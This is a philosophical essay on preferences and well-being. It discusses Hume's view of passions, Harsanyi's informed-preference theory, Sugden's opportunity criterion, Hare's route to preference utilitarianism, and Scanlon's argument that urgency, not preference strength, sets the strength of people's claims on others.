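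People say they would sometimes choose an option that they don't expect to make them happiest, which supports Harsanyi's claim that people want other things besides happiness. The 17 per cent of cases in which they do this may not be mistakes, because someone who chooses a job for its purpose may be better off in it if purpose is part of her good. The other 83 per cent may include mistakes, because the choices were hypothetical and the happiness was predicted. A person who wrongly expects a larger salary to make her happy will say that she would choose it, so her choice will match her prediction even though the prediction is wrong.

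In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) could observe what happened after a real choice. Shortly before the 2018 American midterm elections, they recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then offered $102 to a randomly chosen group of the 61 per cent who would accept less than that. Over 90 per cent of those they paid stayed off Facebook as agreed.

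Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average user. It also raised an index of self-reported well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, by 0.09 standard deviations. This improvement was small, and brief text-message surveys during the four weeks showed no significant improvement. But based on the prices people set, one would have expected them to be noticeably worse off without Facebook. People who had left also knew less about current news, and after the experiment ended they used Facebook over a fifth less.

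Because the researchers assigned people at random, they can attribute the average improvement to leaving Facebook, but they can't tell which individuals gained. They also learned nothing about the effect on the 39 per cent who wanted more money to leave. The participants knew they were giving up Facebook for a study, which may have affected how they described their moods. The price a person sets covers everything she would lose, such as news, invitations and contact with a sister abroad, so a high price doesn't mean she expected to be less happy.

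The researchers also asked people how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for another four weeks. This comes close to testing an informed preference, because those who had just left Facebook now knew what being off it was like. Their price was lower than other people's, but by 13 per cent at most. If they had asked for so much at first only because they overestimated how miserable they would be, the experience should have lowered their price much further. Perhaps a month wasn't long enough for them to learn this, or perhaps most of the price was for something other than their own happiness.

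## Preferences as passions

An observer who treats preferences as evidence has to ask which is misleading him, the amount of money people demand to leave Facebook or what they say about their moods. A follower of David Hume doesn't have to answer, because these people want to be on Facebook, and wanting something is not a claim about what it will do for you.

### Hume's argument

Hume gives the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40, 2.3.3). He thinks reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that an idea is true if it agrees with what it represents. A passion, his word for desires and aversions as well as emotions, represents nothing. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. A passion therefore can't be false, so it can't conflict with reason.

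Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist and when the person has chosen means that won't achieve her end. Ron's wish for the useless medication is an example of the second. Hume says that even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and not the passion, which gives way as soon as the person sees her mistake.

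Apart from such cases, no preference is contrary to reason. Hume writes that he could, without going against reason, prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater.

Hume's example of the lesser good shows that he doesn't identify a person's good with what she prefers. If preferring something made it the greater good, nobody could knowingly prefer the lesser. The retired teacher can therefore say that warm winters would be better for her, and want the organ anyway, without making a mistake.

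People who hold the passion view see no need for a theory of well-being. An observer might want such a theory to find fault with people's preferences, or to explain why he should care about satisfying them. On the passion view, he can fault a preference only for resting on ignorance or error about the facts. Once the teacher knows what the cold is doing to her chest and what the builders charge, he has nothing further to assess. He can also give weight to what she wants simply because she wants it.

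This conclusion goes further than Hume's argument. Under that argument, *reason* cannot condemn a passion, but the observer has passions too. Hume thought that we approve and disapprove of other people's characters through sentiment. An observer who is appalled by the man with the scratched finger, and gives the man's preference no weight, isn't making an error of reason either. If the observer ought to accept people's basic preferences as given, it must be because of some further principle, such as fairness or restraint.

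Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is also hard to believe. The teacher's desire is about an organ, whereas her height isn't about anything. Later Humeans usually grant this and instead distinguish desires from beliefs by their role. If the organ isn't working, she should change her belief that it is, but her desire for it to work calls for changing the organ. This version keeps Hume's conclusion about single desires. But desires with content can conflict, so we can ask that a person's desires be consistent.

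### Are preferences passions?

Even if Hume is right about passions, his argument applies to preferences only if preferences are passions. Hausman treats preferences as judgements, which reason can fault.

In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo argues that preferences are partly made of desires. A traveller may want a glass of cold water and also want to catch her flight, without preferring one to the other, because she has never had to weigh them. If someone tells her that fetching the water will make her miss the flight, she forms a preference. But preferences require desires or aversions. Someone who has none about anything to do with the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 or the fact that 3 + 3 = 6 can't prefer one fact to the other.

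Fanciullo also cites John Pollock's argument that nobody's brain could store a separate preference for every pair of possible situations. A situation that can vary in 300 yes-or-no respects has 2³⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁹⁰. But if a person has a degree of liking for each of the 600 possible answers, she can work out a preference when she needs one. This assumes that likings add up, which they often don't (someone can like mustard and ice cream but not the two together). Still, it is a plausible account of where rankings come from, and it is compatible with Harsanyi's point that a list of someone's desires doesn't reveal her priorities, because Pollock includes the strength of each.

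If preferences come from desires, Hume's argument is more likely to apply to them, but the desires must then include some very unpassionate ones. In an example from Hausman, Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she has promised her husband to stay sober. Fanciullo, using Heathwood's distinction, says that Jill genuinely prefers the wine and prefers the water only in the behavioural sense. Hume would say that a calm passion moves her, one that causes so little commotion that people mistake it for reason. He may be right about Jill, but if whatever moves a person counts as a passion, the claim that all preferences are passions is nearly true by definition, and it can't do much to settle whether Jill had a *reason* to keep her promise.

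### Harsanyi's amendment

Harsanyi calls his account of motivation a modified version of Hume's. He agrees that reason is "inert", a faculty for discovering facts and inventing concepts to make sense of them. He says he departs from Hume in two ways. He holds that our desires and preferences depend on factual assumptions that reason suggests, and he thinks reason suggests ends worth pursuing as well as means to them.

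Suppose someone is choosing between two concerts. One has the better programme, and she may also meet friends there. These are questions of fact, but whether these features attract her, and how much they matter, depends on her attitudes, which come from her temperament, her experience of life and the people around her. Harsanyi concludes that once the factual assumptions are given, psychological drives and not reason determine what she wants.

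Neither change takes him far from Hume, who had already said that passions can rest on false suppositions. Later in the *Treatise* (3.1.1), Hume says that reason can excite a passion by informing us that a proper object of it exists. If a music lover reads in a newspaper that a fine quartet is in town, reason has suggested an end to her in much the same sense as Harsanyi's. On both accounts, she wouldn't care about the news if she didn't already like that kind of music.

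The main difference between Hume and Harsanyi is that Hume corrects a passion only when it rests on a mistaken belief, while Harsanyi also corrects it for what the person has never found out. One of Harsanyi's examples is a man who drinks coffee every morning because he has always found it satisfying. The man hasn't tried many alternatives or looked into their costs and effects on health. He needn't believe anything false, so Hume would have no complaint. Harsanyi says that the man can't conclude that coffee is the best morning drink by his own *informed* preferences, though he adds that with drinks it seldom matters and that a fixed habit saves time. Correcting for ignorance as well as error gives an observer much more to assess.

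Harsanyi sometimes makes claims that facts and drives couldn't support. He describes how people come to value something for its own sake after first valuing it as a means, like an engineering student who begins to find mathematics interesting. He generally approves of this, but warns that making money or keeping fit can take on an intrinsic value that they "do not really deserve". If he means only that a rich man would care less about money if he were better informed, that fits his theory. But if the man learns everything relevant and is still as keen on money, Harsanyi has to withdraw the word "deserve". He also says that Socrates's scholarly values are presumably much superior, intrinsically, to those of a narrowly hedonistic fool. Most people would agree, but the superiority can't come from Socrates's drives, since the fool has drives too.

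### Maurice's holidays

Many people who admire Hume don't accept that *every* preference is beyond criticism. They think reason can't tell a person what to prefer, but can require her preferences to be consistent with one another. Above all, it can require them to be transitive, as they must be for economists to represent them with a utility function. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable.

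His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and staying at home when the alternative is Rome. But when the alternative is staying at home, he prefers mountaineering. His preferences seem circular, so the moderate Humean calls them irrational.

Maurice has an explanation. Mountaineering frightens him, which is why he would rather go to Rome, and sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. In his view, there are two ways of staying at home. Let H₁ be staying at home having turned down Rome, and H₂ staying at home having turned down the mountains. Maurice's preferences then run

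H₁ > Rome > mountaineering > H₂,

and there is no circle.

This seems a fair defence of Maurice, but anyone can defend cyclic preferences the same way. A woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can say that tea when she could have had cocoa is a different option from tea when she could have had coffee. If people can divide up the options however they like, nobody ever violates transitivity. For transitivity to rule anything out, somebody has to decide which differences count. Broome proposes that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, while a rejected cup of cocoa presumably isn't. But then the woman is rationally required to be indifferent between the two cups of tea, whatever she feels about them, and a Humean was supposed to do without requirements on what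 people prefer.

A Humean could let Maurice's own preferences decide. He is consistent if he prefers H₁ to H₂, because they are then different outcomes for him, but his preferences are circular if he is indifferent between them. However, Maurice can never choose between H₁ and H₂, because he gets H₁ only by choosing between home and Rome, and H₂ isn't available in that choice. An observer therefore can't tell from his choices whether he prefers H₁ to H₂. Broome doubts that a Humean can explain what it would be for Maurice to have this preference. If the observer credits him with it because it makes his other preferences consistent, he can never be found inconsistent. If Maurice decides by asking whether cowardice makes staying at home worse, he is making a judgement about what is better.

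This is very damaging to accounts that define preference by choice, but less so to those that treat preferences as passions. According to Fanciullo, preferences also affect what people notice and what pleases or upsets them. Maurice might wince when he imagines H₂ and feel cheerful about H₁, which would be some evidence of a preference he can never act on. People also have preferences about yesterday's weather, though they cannot choose it.

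But if the woman winces at the wrong cup of tea, this Humean has to acquit her as well. An observer can still use consistency to fault people who have conflicting preferences and no feeling about the differences between the options, but not people whose feelings are odd enough. The same difficulty affects the earlier example of someone who pays £1 for each of three swaps and ends up where she started. An observer can say that she wasted £3 only if the A she has at the end is no different, for her, from the A she began with.

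### Opportunity without consistency

The economist Robert Sugden accepts the extreme position that Broome's argument seems to leave. In *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* (2006), he rejects the common reading that Hume considers an action rational if it best satisfies the agent's desires, given her beliefs. On Sugden's reading, Hume doesn't call actions rational at all. Desires are feelings that move people, with no propositional content, so the rules of logic don't apply to them. Psychologists can discover regularities in desires, but a person whose desires are irregular hasn't broken any rule of reason.

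Most economists would find this alarming, because they use consistent preferences to measure how well people are doing. In *Taking Unconsidered Preferences Seriously* (2006), Sugden argues that economists can respect what people want without assuming that they have thought about it or that they will want the same thing tomorrow. Suppose a woman takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. A theorist of informed preference tries to work out which she would choose if the display didn't influence her. Sugden doubts that there has to be an answer, because she may simply want what catches her eye.

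He thinks she does have an interest in being able to get what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he replaces preference satisfaction with opportunity as the standard. A counter with cake and fruit offers her more opportunity than one with fruit alone, and the observer can say so without knowing her tastes. Sugden also shows, in a model of an exchange economy, that competitive markets can do well by such a standard even if people's preferences are incoherent. He thinks of the chooser as someone who treats all her choices as her own, including those she would now make differently. On this view, the person who paid £3 to end up with A has no complaint, because she could have kept her money at every step.

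Jack, a smoker who has gone to a doctor for help against his own choices, would be glad if the corner shop stopped selling cigarettes. Judged by his opportunities, though, he would be worse off. Sugden's chooser identifies with each of her choices as she makes it, which does not describe Jack well.

Another difficulty is that in most pairs of opportunity sets, neither contains the other. One town may have a library and another a swimming pool. Sugden offers a way to compare such sets in a chapter for Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). He begins with a person's own preferences. Ranulph's favourite pursuit is hauling a sledge across Antarctica. Suppose he regards a year of this as just as good as being free to spend £500,000 on whatever he likes at current prices, while an average person's consumption is worth £10,000 to that person by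 the same test. We can understand these figures without imagining the joys of sledging, because everybody has some use for spending power.

On these figures alone, however, Ranulph would count as very well off only because he has unusual tastes. Sugden wants a measure of a person's opportunities that doesn't depend on that person's tastes, so he asks how desirable something is to people in general. He compares this property to being yellow. A daffodil is yellow because it generally looks yellow to people, and it is still yellow in the dark. Similarly, an expensive Mercedes is a desirable car because it tends to arouse desire, even if some people don't want one and whether or not it deserves to be desired.

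For an opportunity set S, let Vᵢ(S) be the money value that a person with preferences i would put on the best option in S, and let πᵢ be the share of people in some reference group who have those preferences. Sugden's measure is the average

V(S) = Σ πᵢVᵢ(S).

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, one values the Antarctic year at £500,000 and the other 99 value it at £1,000. A person whose only option is the Antarctic year then has opportunities worth £5,990, the group's average valuation. The figure is the same whether that person is Ranulph or a man who hates snow.

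Sugden calls the proposal Humean because it uses the desires people actually have, rational or not. But an observer who adopts it no longer weighs a person's passions by their strength. The teacher's longing for organ pipes doesn't make her opportunities any better or worse, and it gives her no special claim. The observer considers what people like her could do with what she has. Sugden lets the reference group depend on age, sex and health, and leaves open which other differences people should take responsibility for themselves. He also admits that the choice of reference prices is somewhat arbitrary, so Ranulph could complain that his hobby looks extravagant only because sledging supplies are expensive.

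The measure also needs well-behaved preferences, since without them Vᵢ(S) may not exist. In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Sugden says that neither of the usual defences of this assumption convinces him completely. Paul Samuelson argued that it fits most of what people choose, and Leonard Savage that consistency is a requirement of rationality, rather like logic. Sugden accepts the assumption there for the sake of argument. So the measure can compare the library with the swimming pool, but only if people are more consistent than the woman at the counter. His other standard works for her but can't make that comparison.

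Sugden rejects the assumption that a consistent set of preferences lies hidden behind people's inconsistent choices. He doesn't say that nothing is good for anybody, or that people can't be wrong about the facts. He also agrees with John Rawls that nobody can rank different ways of life from a neutral standpoint, because each of us judges them by some conception of the good that others may not share. Sugden concedes that this argument will have less force for readers who believe that some things are valuable in any life, and says that he can only record that he sides with Rawls. This is candid, but it doesn't refute a list theorist who disagrees.

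Sugden also leaves well-being out because of the audience he wants to address. In *The Behavioural Economist and the Social Planner* (2013), he observes that economists usually write as if advising an impartial planner who wants to do what is best for everyone. He would rather address citizens, and show them arrangements that each has reason to accept from her own point of view. A planner may need to know what is good for the teacher, but neighbours deciding whether to make an agreement with her need only know what she will agree to.

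### Why one person's passion should move another

The teacher's longing for the organ motivates her, but it is much less clear why it should give the trustees of the hardship fund a reason to act. Theories of well-being offer at least part of an answer, since most people think that another person's good matters. On the passion view, her longing is just a state she is in. If it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, it can't be contrary to reason for the trustees to ignore her.

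Hume thought that people do care, because of sympathy. When we form a lively enough idea of somebody's distress, the idea turns into distress of our own. But this is a psychological claim, and Hume knew that we sympathise more with friends and neighbours than with strangers. It explains why kind trustees would be moved, but it doesn't give the others a reason to care.

R. M. Hare tried to show that reasoning about what one ought to do leads to the same result without any help from natural kindness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, sets out the argument with an example. On a beautiful day, a lecturer wants to cycle to the office, where two students are waiting for him. John and Mary would both like him to take the car and come quickly. Suppose that his preference for cycling has strength 4, and that theirs against it have strengths 3 and 2. (Hare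 takes it more or less for granted that one can compare strengths in this way.)

For Hare, a moral judgement is a prescription that applies to every situation of the same kind, no matter who occupies which position. If the lecturer says that he ought to cycle, he also prescribes cycling for the case in which he is John, with John's character and dislike of waiting, and for the case in which he is Mary. So he has to imagine being each of them. Hare then claims that nobody can fully know what he would prefer in an imagined situation without *now* having an equally strong preference about that situation. Once the lecturer understands his students, he has three preferences of his own. He balances them as he would any others, gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and takes the car.

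If the argument worked, it would close the gap. The students' wishes would give the lecturer a reason because he couldn't understand those wishes without coming to share them, at least for cases in which he is a student.

But the claim about imagined preferences is doubtful. As Rabinowicz points out, someone who knows that he would enjoy causing pain if he were a sadist doesn't thereby want to cause pain in that case. Hare bases the claim on the meaning of "I", because calling an imagined person "I" already means taking his side. Rabinowicz suggests that it may instead be a requirement of rationality for well-integrated people. Neither version suits a strict Humean. Hare says that a certain piece of knowledge requires a certain passion, but if Hume is right, the lecturer could know exactly how John feels and not mind at all.

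G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found another gap, which remains even if one accepts Hare's claim. Ordinarily, a person's conflicting desires concern the same situation, but the lecturer's three preferences concern different ones. He wants to cycle in the actual case, and he wants not to cycle in the imaginary cases in which he is John or Mary. If he now gets on his bicycle, he satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others, because he isn't John or Mary, so he has no conflicting preferences to balance.

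Hare combines the preferences by extending one of them to all the cases and checking whether it outweighs the opposing preference in each. This gives the right result with one student, since the stronger preference wins, but not with two. The lecturer's 4 outweighs John's 3 in one imaginary case and Mary's 2 in the other, but is never weighed against both together, so he cycles. Persson proposed that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. The average for cycling is then −⅓, so he drives. Hare didn't want a moral argument that relies on pretending, and Rabinowicz agrees that nobody has really accepted a conclusion drawn from pretended premises.

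Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested that the lecturer should adopt the single preference about all three cases that requires the least change to his existing preferences. If he measures the change by ordinary geometrical distance, he again gets the average, −⅓. But other measures give other answers. Suppose three people's preferences are 6, 0 and −3. The best compromise by geometrical distance is 1, which favours the action. If the lecturer instead adds up the sizes of the three changes, the best compromise is 0, and it would still be 0 if the first person's preference were 600. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why the measure that yields utilitarianism should be the right one.

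Rabinowicz finds more promise in Daniel Elstein's suggestion that the lecturer first turn each of his three preferences into a provisional moral judgement covering all the cases, and only then balance them. This does produce a conflict and gives the result Hare wanted. But Rabinowicz says he doesn't really know what entitles the lecturer to turn a mere preference into even a provisional moral judgement, and for the passion view that is the step that needed justifying.

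Zeno Vendler thought that the problem of the missing conflict was an illusion. When the lecturer imagines being John, he imagines *this* world from John's position, not a different world in which the two have changed places. All three preferences therefore concern the same situation, and they do conflict. Rabinowicz finds this attractive, but argues that it undermines the other half of Hare's argument, in which the lecturer adopts the imagined preferences out of concern for himself. If the lecturer is only imagining John being John, concern for himself has no bearing on it. So Hare has explained why the lecturer should make John's preferences his own only if the person the lecturer imagines is himself, and in that case the preferences don't conflict.

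Even a repaired version would work only on people trying to reach a moral judgement, so it would have no effect on a lecturer who doesn't care what he ought to do.

Mutual advantage is a less ambitious answer, and it fits better with Sugden's proposal to address citizens. Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Neither feels any kindness toward the other, but each will lose his harvest if he works alone. Your wish to save your corn gives me a reason to help you today because I need your help tomorrow. I don't have to imagine being you, ask whether corn is good for you, or compare the strength of our wishes. I can also sell Ranulph a sledge without seeing any point in crossing Antarctica.

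This is all the passion view needs to explain why people should trade and keep their agreements. It explains much less about the hardship fund, since the teacher has nothing that the trustees want. A contractarian could say that the fund is a kind of insurance, which the parishioners support because any of them might be cold one day. That would justify the heating oil but probably not the organ pipes, and it would not cover people who could never have paid in. Hume recognized this problem in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He says that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing in justice. A person too ill to work or to threaten anybody may want things as badly as Ranulph does. But if mutual advantage is the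 only reason to consider what others want, nobody has a reason to consider what she wants unless somebody with something to offer already cares about her.

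## Reasons for preferences and the strength of claims

A person with nothing to offer in return can still give reasons for what she wants. If a woman who is too ill to work asks for a blanket because she is cold, most people will think they have a reason to fetch one, whether or not she can do anything for them. The trustees of the hardship fund may feel the same about the retired teacher. They want nothing from her, but it matters to them that her house is freezing. The cold seems to move them more than the strength of her wishes does, since she wants the organ pipes more than the heating. An observer who judges claims by the reasons behind them may therefore have to tell people that their strongest preferences count for less than weaker ones.

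### Three demands on a preference

Before acting on a person's preference, an observer can require that it be consistent with her other preferences, that she have reasons for it, or that her reasons be ones other people can accept.

Moderate Humeans require only that preferences be consistent. Fumagalli requires them to be reasonably consistent and reasonably informed. Harsanyi also assumes consistency, because inconsistent preferences don't yield a utility function. Sugden, unusually, doesn't require consistency.

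A consistent preference can still be strange. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and that he will hate it when it comes, so he isn't misinformed. His ranking is consistent, but he seems to have no reason for it, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

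Parfit and Scanlon both think that people's reasons come from facts about the things they want, and hardly ever from the wanting. Scanlon thinks that desiring a drink involves repeatedly noticing things that seem to count in favour of having one, and that these appearances can be correct or incorrect. Hume thought that no passion could be mistaken in this way.

Scanlon also denies that people decide what to do by comparing the strength of their desires. Tanyi quotes his claim that this picture can't account for some familiar features of practical thinking. Suppose one of the trustees has a sister who has applied to the fund. He wants her to get the money, but he judges that her being his sister is no reason at all to give it to her, so he doesn't weigh this desire against the other applicants' needs. A Humean can reply that the trustee also wants to run the fund fairly, which includes wanting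 to keep his affection for his sister out of the decision. The trustee would probably say that he wants to run the fund fairly because he has good reason to, and the original disagreement would remain.

Harsanyi recognises "unreasoned" preferences, which people form with little or no deliberation, and he thinks these mostly serve them well. On his theory, such a preference counts if the person would keep it if fully informed, even if she has never thought about why she has it.

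Philosophers who demand reasons that others can accept are mainly concerned with what people owe one another. In Scanlon's later moral theory, people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so someone who wants help has to offer reasons that those who would bear the burden can accept. They can accept a reason without sharing it. A prison governor may think that God does not forbid pork, and still accept that a Muslim prisoner's faith is a reason to cook him something else. But the governor can consistently provide the meals and refuse to pay for a pilgrimage, even though the prisoner may have equally good religious reasons to want both.

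### The monument and the decent diet

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that the strength of a person's preference doesn't determine the strength of his claim on others. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god.

1. Almost any theory of right and wrong requires a standard for comparing what different people stand to gain or lose.
2. Such a standard is subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of those people, and objective otherwise.
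3. On a subjective standard, a man who prefers one thing to another has at least as strong a claim to help with the first as with the second.
4. This man prefers the monument to a decent diet, since he would give up the diet for it.
5. But his claim to help with the monument is not as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

It follows that the standard behind our judgements about claims is not subjective.

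The paper, which Scanlon (2003) reprinted in *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, opens by explaining how widely the first premise applies. Utilitarians compare benefits and burdens directly, but Rawls also needs such comparisons to argue for his principles of justice, and so does anyone who defends a system of rights by what it does for people. Only someone who thinks rights need no defence could do without these comparisons.

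A preference theorist may object that the man's willingness to go hungry for his monument doesn't show how strong his preferences are compared with anyone else's. Suppose a decent diet is worth 10 units to most people. If it is also worth 10 to this man and the monument is worth 12, a subjective standard gives his monument priority over a stranger's dinner, which Scanlon finds unacceptable. If instead the man cares little about food, so that his diet is worth 3 and the monument 5, the stranger's dinner comes first. But this case has another bad result, because the man's own claim to food is so weak that, under the same standard, officials in a famine should feed him last.

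Harsanyi, as a rule utilitarian, could try to explain the fifth premise in terms of preferences. If officials paid for whatever people said they wanted more than food, many would exaggerate how much they wanted it. An official can see that someone is thin but not how devout he is. Food also does a lot of good for its price. A rule that put food first might therefore satisfy people's preferences better in the long run.

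These practical considerations explain public policy well, but they don't cover every case. Suppose a traveller who will never come back knows that the man is sincere, and can buy him either a year's meals or, for the same money, stone for the monument. If the man still has a stronger claim to the meals, the practical considerations can't be the reason. Some people will agree that he does. Others would ask him which he wanted. Sobel would too, because his autonomy principle lets a person decide what his own moral weight counts towards.

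A monument to a god may also seem too remote from the man's own life to be a fair test. A case that de Vita adapts from Kenneth Arrow doesn't have this problem. One person is content with water and soybean flour, while another is terribly unhappy without fine food and wine. If a society wants both to be equally satisfied, it has to spend far more on the second, and most people think he has no claim to the extra money.

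De Vita describes the lover of fine wine as the more efficient consumer, but the wine lover seems to be the less efficient one, since he needs more money to reach the same satisfaction. The example is therefore an objection to *equalising* satisfaction, and much less to Harsanyi's aim of maximising the total. If £10 of soybean flour brings one person 8 units of satisfaction and £10 of wine brings the other only 2, Harsanyi would buy the flour. He would buy wine only when another £10 spent on it did more good than another £10 spent on flour. De Vita's more general point, which he takes from Ronald Dworkin, is harder to answer. An observer needs some idea of a fair share to decide how far such demands are reasonable, and he can't get it from the content or intensity of people's preferences.

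Scanlon thinks we appear to use objective criteria, but that the reasons why we should do so seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". For example, we might naturally say that food is more urgent than a monument because people have a stronger claim to it, and then that their claim is stronger because food is more urgent. One could break the circle by pointing out that hunger weakens people and makes it difficult for them to do anything else they care about, such as building monuments. But a preference theorist can use this reason too, since it appeals to other things that people want.

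### What others owe him and what is good for him

Even if Scanlon's argument succeeds, the monument may be the best thing in the man's life. The argument is about what the man can ask of others, and its conclusion would be the same even if everyone agreed that the monument would do him more good than a year of dinners.

One could therefore accept both Harsanyi's account of the man's good and Scanlon's account of the man's claims on others. Harsanyi would have to change his theory to accept both, because he builds social utility out of individual utilities. Once he has removed external preferences, a stronger preference makes a larger difference to the total, and so to what others ought to do. Scanlon's objection applies to this part of the theory, which one could reject while keeping the principle of preference autonomy.

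List theorists can't judge the strength of a claim from their lists alone either, because the greater benefit may give other people less reason to help, as with Kilimanjaro and the headache. An objective standard of urgency is therefore different from an objective theory of well-being, and someone could consistently accept one and reject the other.

### Friendship and solitary creatures

Scanlon later defended an objective theory of well-being as well. According to Harsanyi's discussion of Scanlon's papers from 1989 and 1991, Scanlon holds that a person's well-being depends on the substantive goods available to her, where a substantive good is anything that makes a life better. His examples come from Parfit's list. Scanlon says that people desire friendship because they understand that it is good for them, and that their desire doesn't make it good.

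Harsanyi agrees that, impulses aside, when we desire something we assume it will be good for us to have it. But he asks how we know this. In the case of friends, he thinks we know from experience that they satisfy our need for fellowship and emotional support, help us in practical ways, and give us new interests. Scanlon could accept all of this as an account of how people *find out* that friendship is good. This account supports Harsanyi only if satisfying those needs and interests is also what makes friendship good.

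To show that it is, Harsanyi uses his solitary creatures, for whom friendship might be useful in an emergency but would have no intrinsic value. Science and philosophy would have no intrinsic value for creatures who lacked curiosity and disliked intellectual effort. Harsanyi adds that even among human beings, the friendship of a very fine person is worth little to someone who shares none of that person's interests.

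The example is persuasive, but these creatures differ from us in two ways. They don't want company, and they couldn't enjoy it. Scanlon can say that friendship is good for anyone capable of it, and that these creatures aren't capable of it. A better test would be a creature that could enjoy friendship and knew exactly what it was like, but still didn't want it. It is far less obvious that such a creature would gain nothing from friendship.

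Harsanyi also complains that Scanlon, by his own admission, doesn't explain what makes all the substantive goods valuable. Harsanyi thinks they are obviously valuable because they are the objects of basic desires, which people largely share because they have the same human nature and the same biological and psychological needs. This would explain why philosophers' lists of these goods are so similar. But suppose a man lacks one of the common desires, such as the desire for friendship. If friendship is good for him because *most* people want it, then other people's preferences define his good, which Harsanyi's principle forbids. If friendship is good for someone only when he would want it himself, then human nature explains why it is good for nearly everyone but doesn't make it good for this man.

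James Griffin attacked the same sort of explanation in *Against the Taste Model* (1991). On the taste model, valuing accomplishment or friendship is like enjoying coffee. Some people like it and some don't, and nobody is making a mistake. Griffin thought that people deciding how to live don't treat their values this way. A woman deciding whether to devote her life to research wants to know whether it would achieve anything worthwhile, and she can be wrong about that. If she comes to see what is worthwhile in it, her wanting it doesn't depend on also happening to have a taste for it.

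Harsanyi replies by asking how anyone could recognise the "nonnatural" qualities that he thinks Griffin's view requires. This seems a little unfair. Griffin could say that the woman looks at ordinary features of the research, such as whether it will cure a disease or only repeat what others have done, and that seeing why these matter is not like detecting an extra quality. Harsanyi can still ask why they should matter to *her*, and Griffin would need to answer that. Harsanyi seems unsure how far Griffin's view is from his own. He calls Griffin's views quite close to informed-preference theory in one note and somewhat similar to Scanlon's in another.

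### Counting blades of grass

People usually want what is good for them, so in most cases nobody can tell whether they want things because those things are good or whether wanting them makes them good. To find out, an observer would need a person who has all the relevant information, makes no errors, and still prefers something that other people consider worthless. The best-known candidate is Rawls's example of a man who enjoys counting blades of grass.

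Rawls accepted that this man's good consists in a life built around counting grass. But Rawls was imagining someone who by nature enjoys nothing else and whom nobody can feasibly change. A list theorist can agree with him about such a man. Friendship and mathematical discovery may be better things than counting grass, but this man can't enjoy them, and pleasure is on most lists. Like Harsanyi's solitary creatures, he lacks both the desire for the usual goods and the capacity to benefit from them.

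Suppose instead that he has tried friends and theorems and knows he could be just as happy with them. He also enjoys counting, and on reflection he prefers it. According to Harsanyi, counting is better for him if his preference isn't compulsive. Scanlon and Griffin would ask what he sees in it. He might say that the work is peaceful, or that he loves the slight irregularities of a mown lawn. Either answer would make his choice easier to understand, though a list theorist could still think he was missing something. People disagree about this man, and each side can describe the case in a way that favors its own view.

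Suppose that he doesn't enjoy counting. He isn't curious about the totals, nothing about the activity attracts him, and he can't say why he ranks it first, though his ranking is consistent and he knows all the facts. It is hard to believe that a day of counting does him any good, or that turning on radios benefits Quinn's Radio Man. This counts against the idea that merely preferring something is enough to make it good for a person. However, it doesn't show that friendship would be good for him if it attracted him just as little. Perhaps a person's life goes well only when he is drawn to things that are worth being drawn to, in which case neither his desire nor the thing's worth fully explains why something is good for him.

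The grass-counter's claims on other people are much easier to judge. If he asked the trustees for a folding stool and a tally counter, they would probably help everyone with a cold house first, whichever theory of his good was true.

### Broome on beliefs about the good

In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, a chapter in the book by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Broome uses "preferencism" to mean the view that people's preferences alone determine what is good, both for each person and overall. He thinks the view is false, but his objection doesn't rely on intuitions about cases, because he recognises that utilitarians would often tell the rest of us to change our intuitions. He asks instead whether preferencism and utilitarianism are compatible.

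Utilitarians add up the good of different people, and Harsanyi hoped to derive this addition from preferences. One of his premises was that if everyone prefers one prospect to another, the first is better. The others were that each person's preferences, and the ranking of prospects as better or worse, follow the rules of expected utility. Broome objects that people may disagree about probabilities, and that the premises then contradict one another. Suppose Ann and Bob have £100 each and bet all of it against each other on whether Scotland will leave the United Kingdom. To each, £200 is worth 14 units, £100 is worth 10, and having nothing is worth 0. Each is 80 per cent sure of winning, so each expects 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 units from the bet and prefers it to keeping the £100. But the total will be 14 whoever wins, and it would have been 20 without the bet. A utilitarian therefore can't call the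 bet the better prospect, even though both Ann and Bob prefer it.

Broome concludes that a preferencist should apply Harsanyi's first premise only to final outcomes and must get the addition from some other source. He doesn't consider this a serious defeat, because preferencism is mainly a view about what is good for individuals.

Preferencism about individuals holds that one outcome is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Broome points out that this could be true because people always work out what is better for them and then prefer it. No preferencist would welcome that explanation, since preferencism needs the outcome to be better for her because she prefers it.

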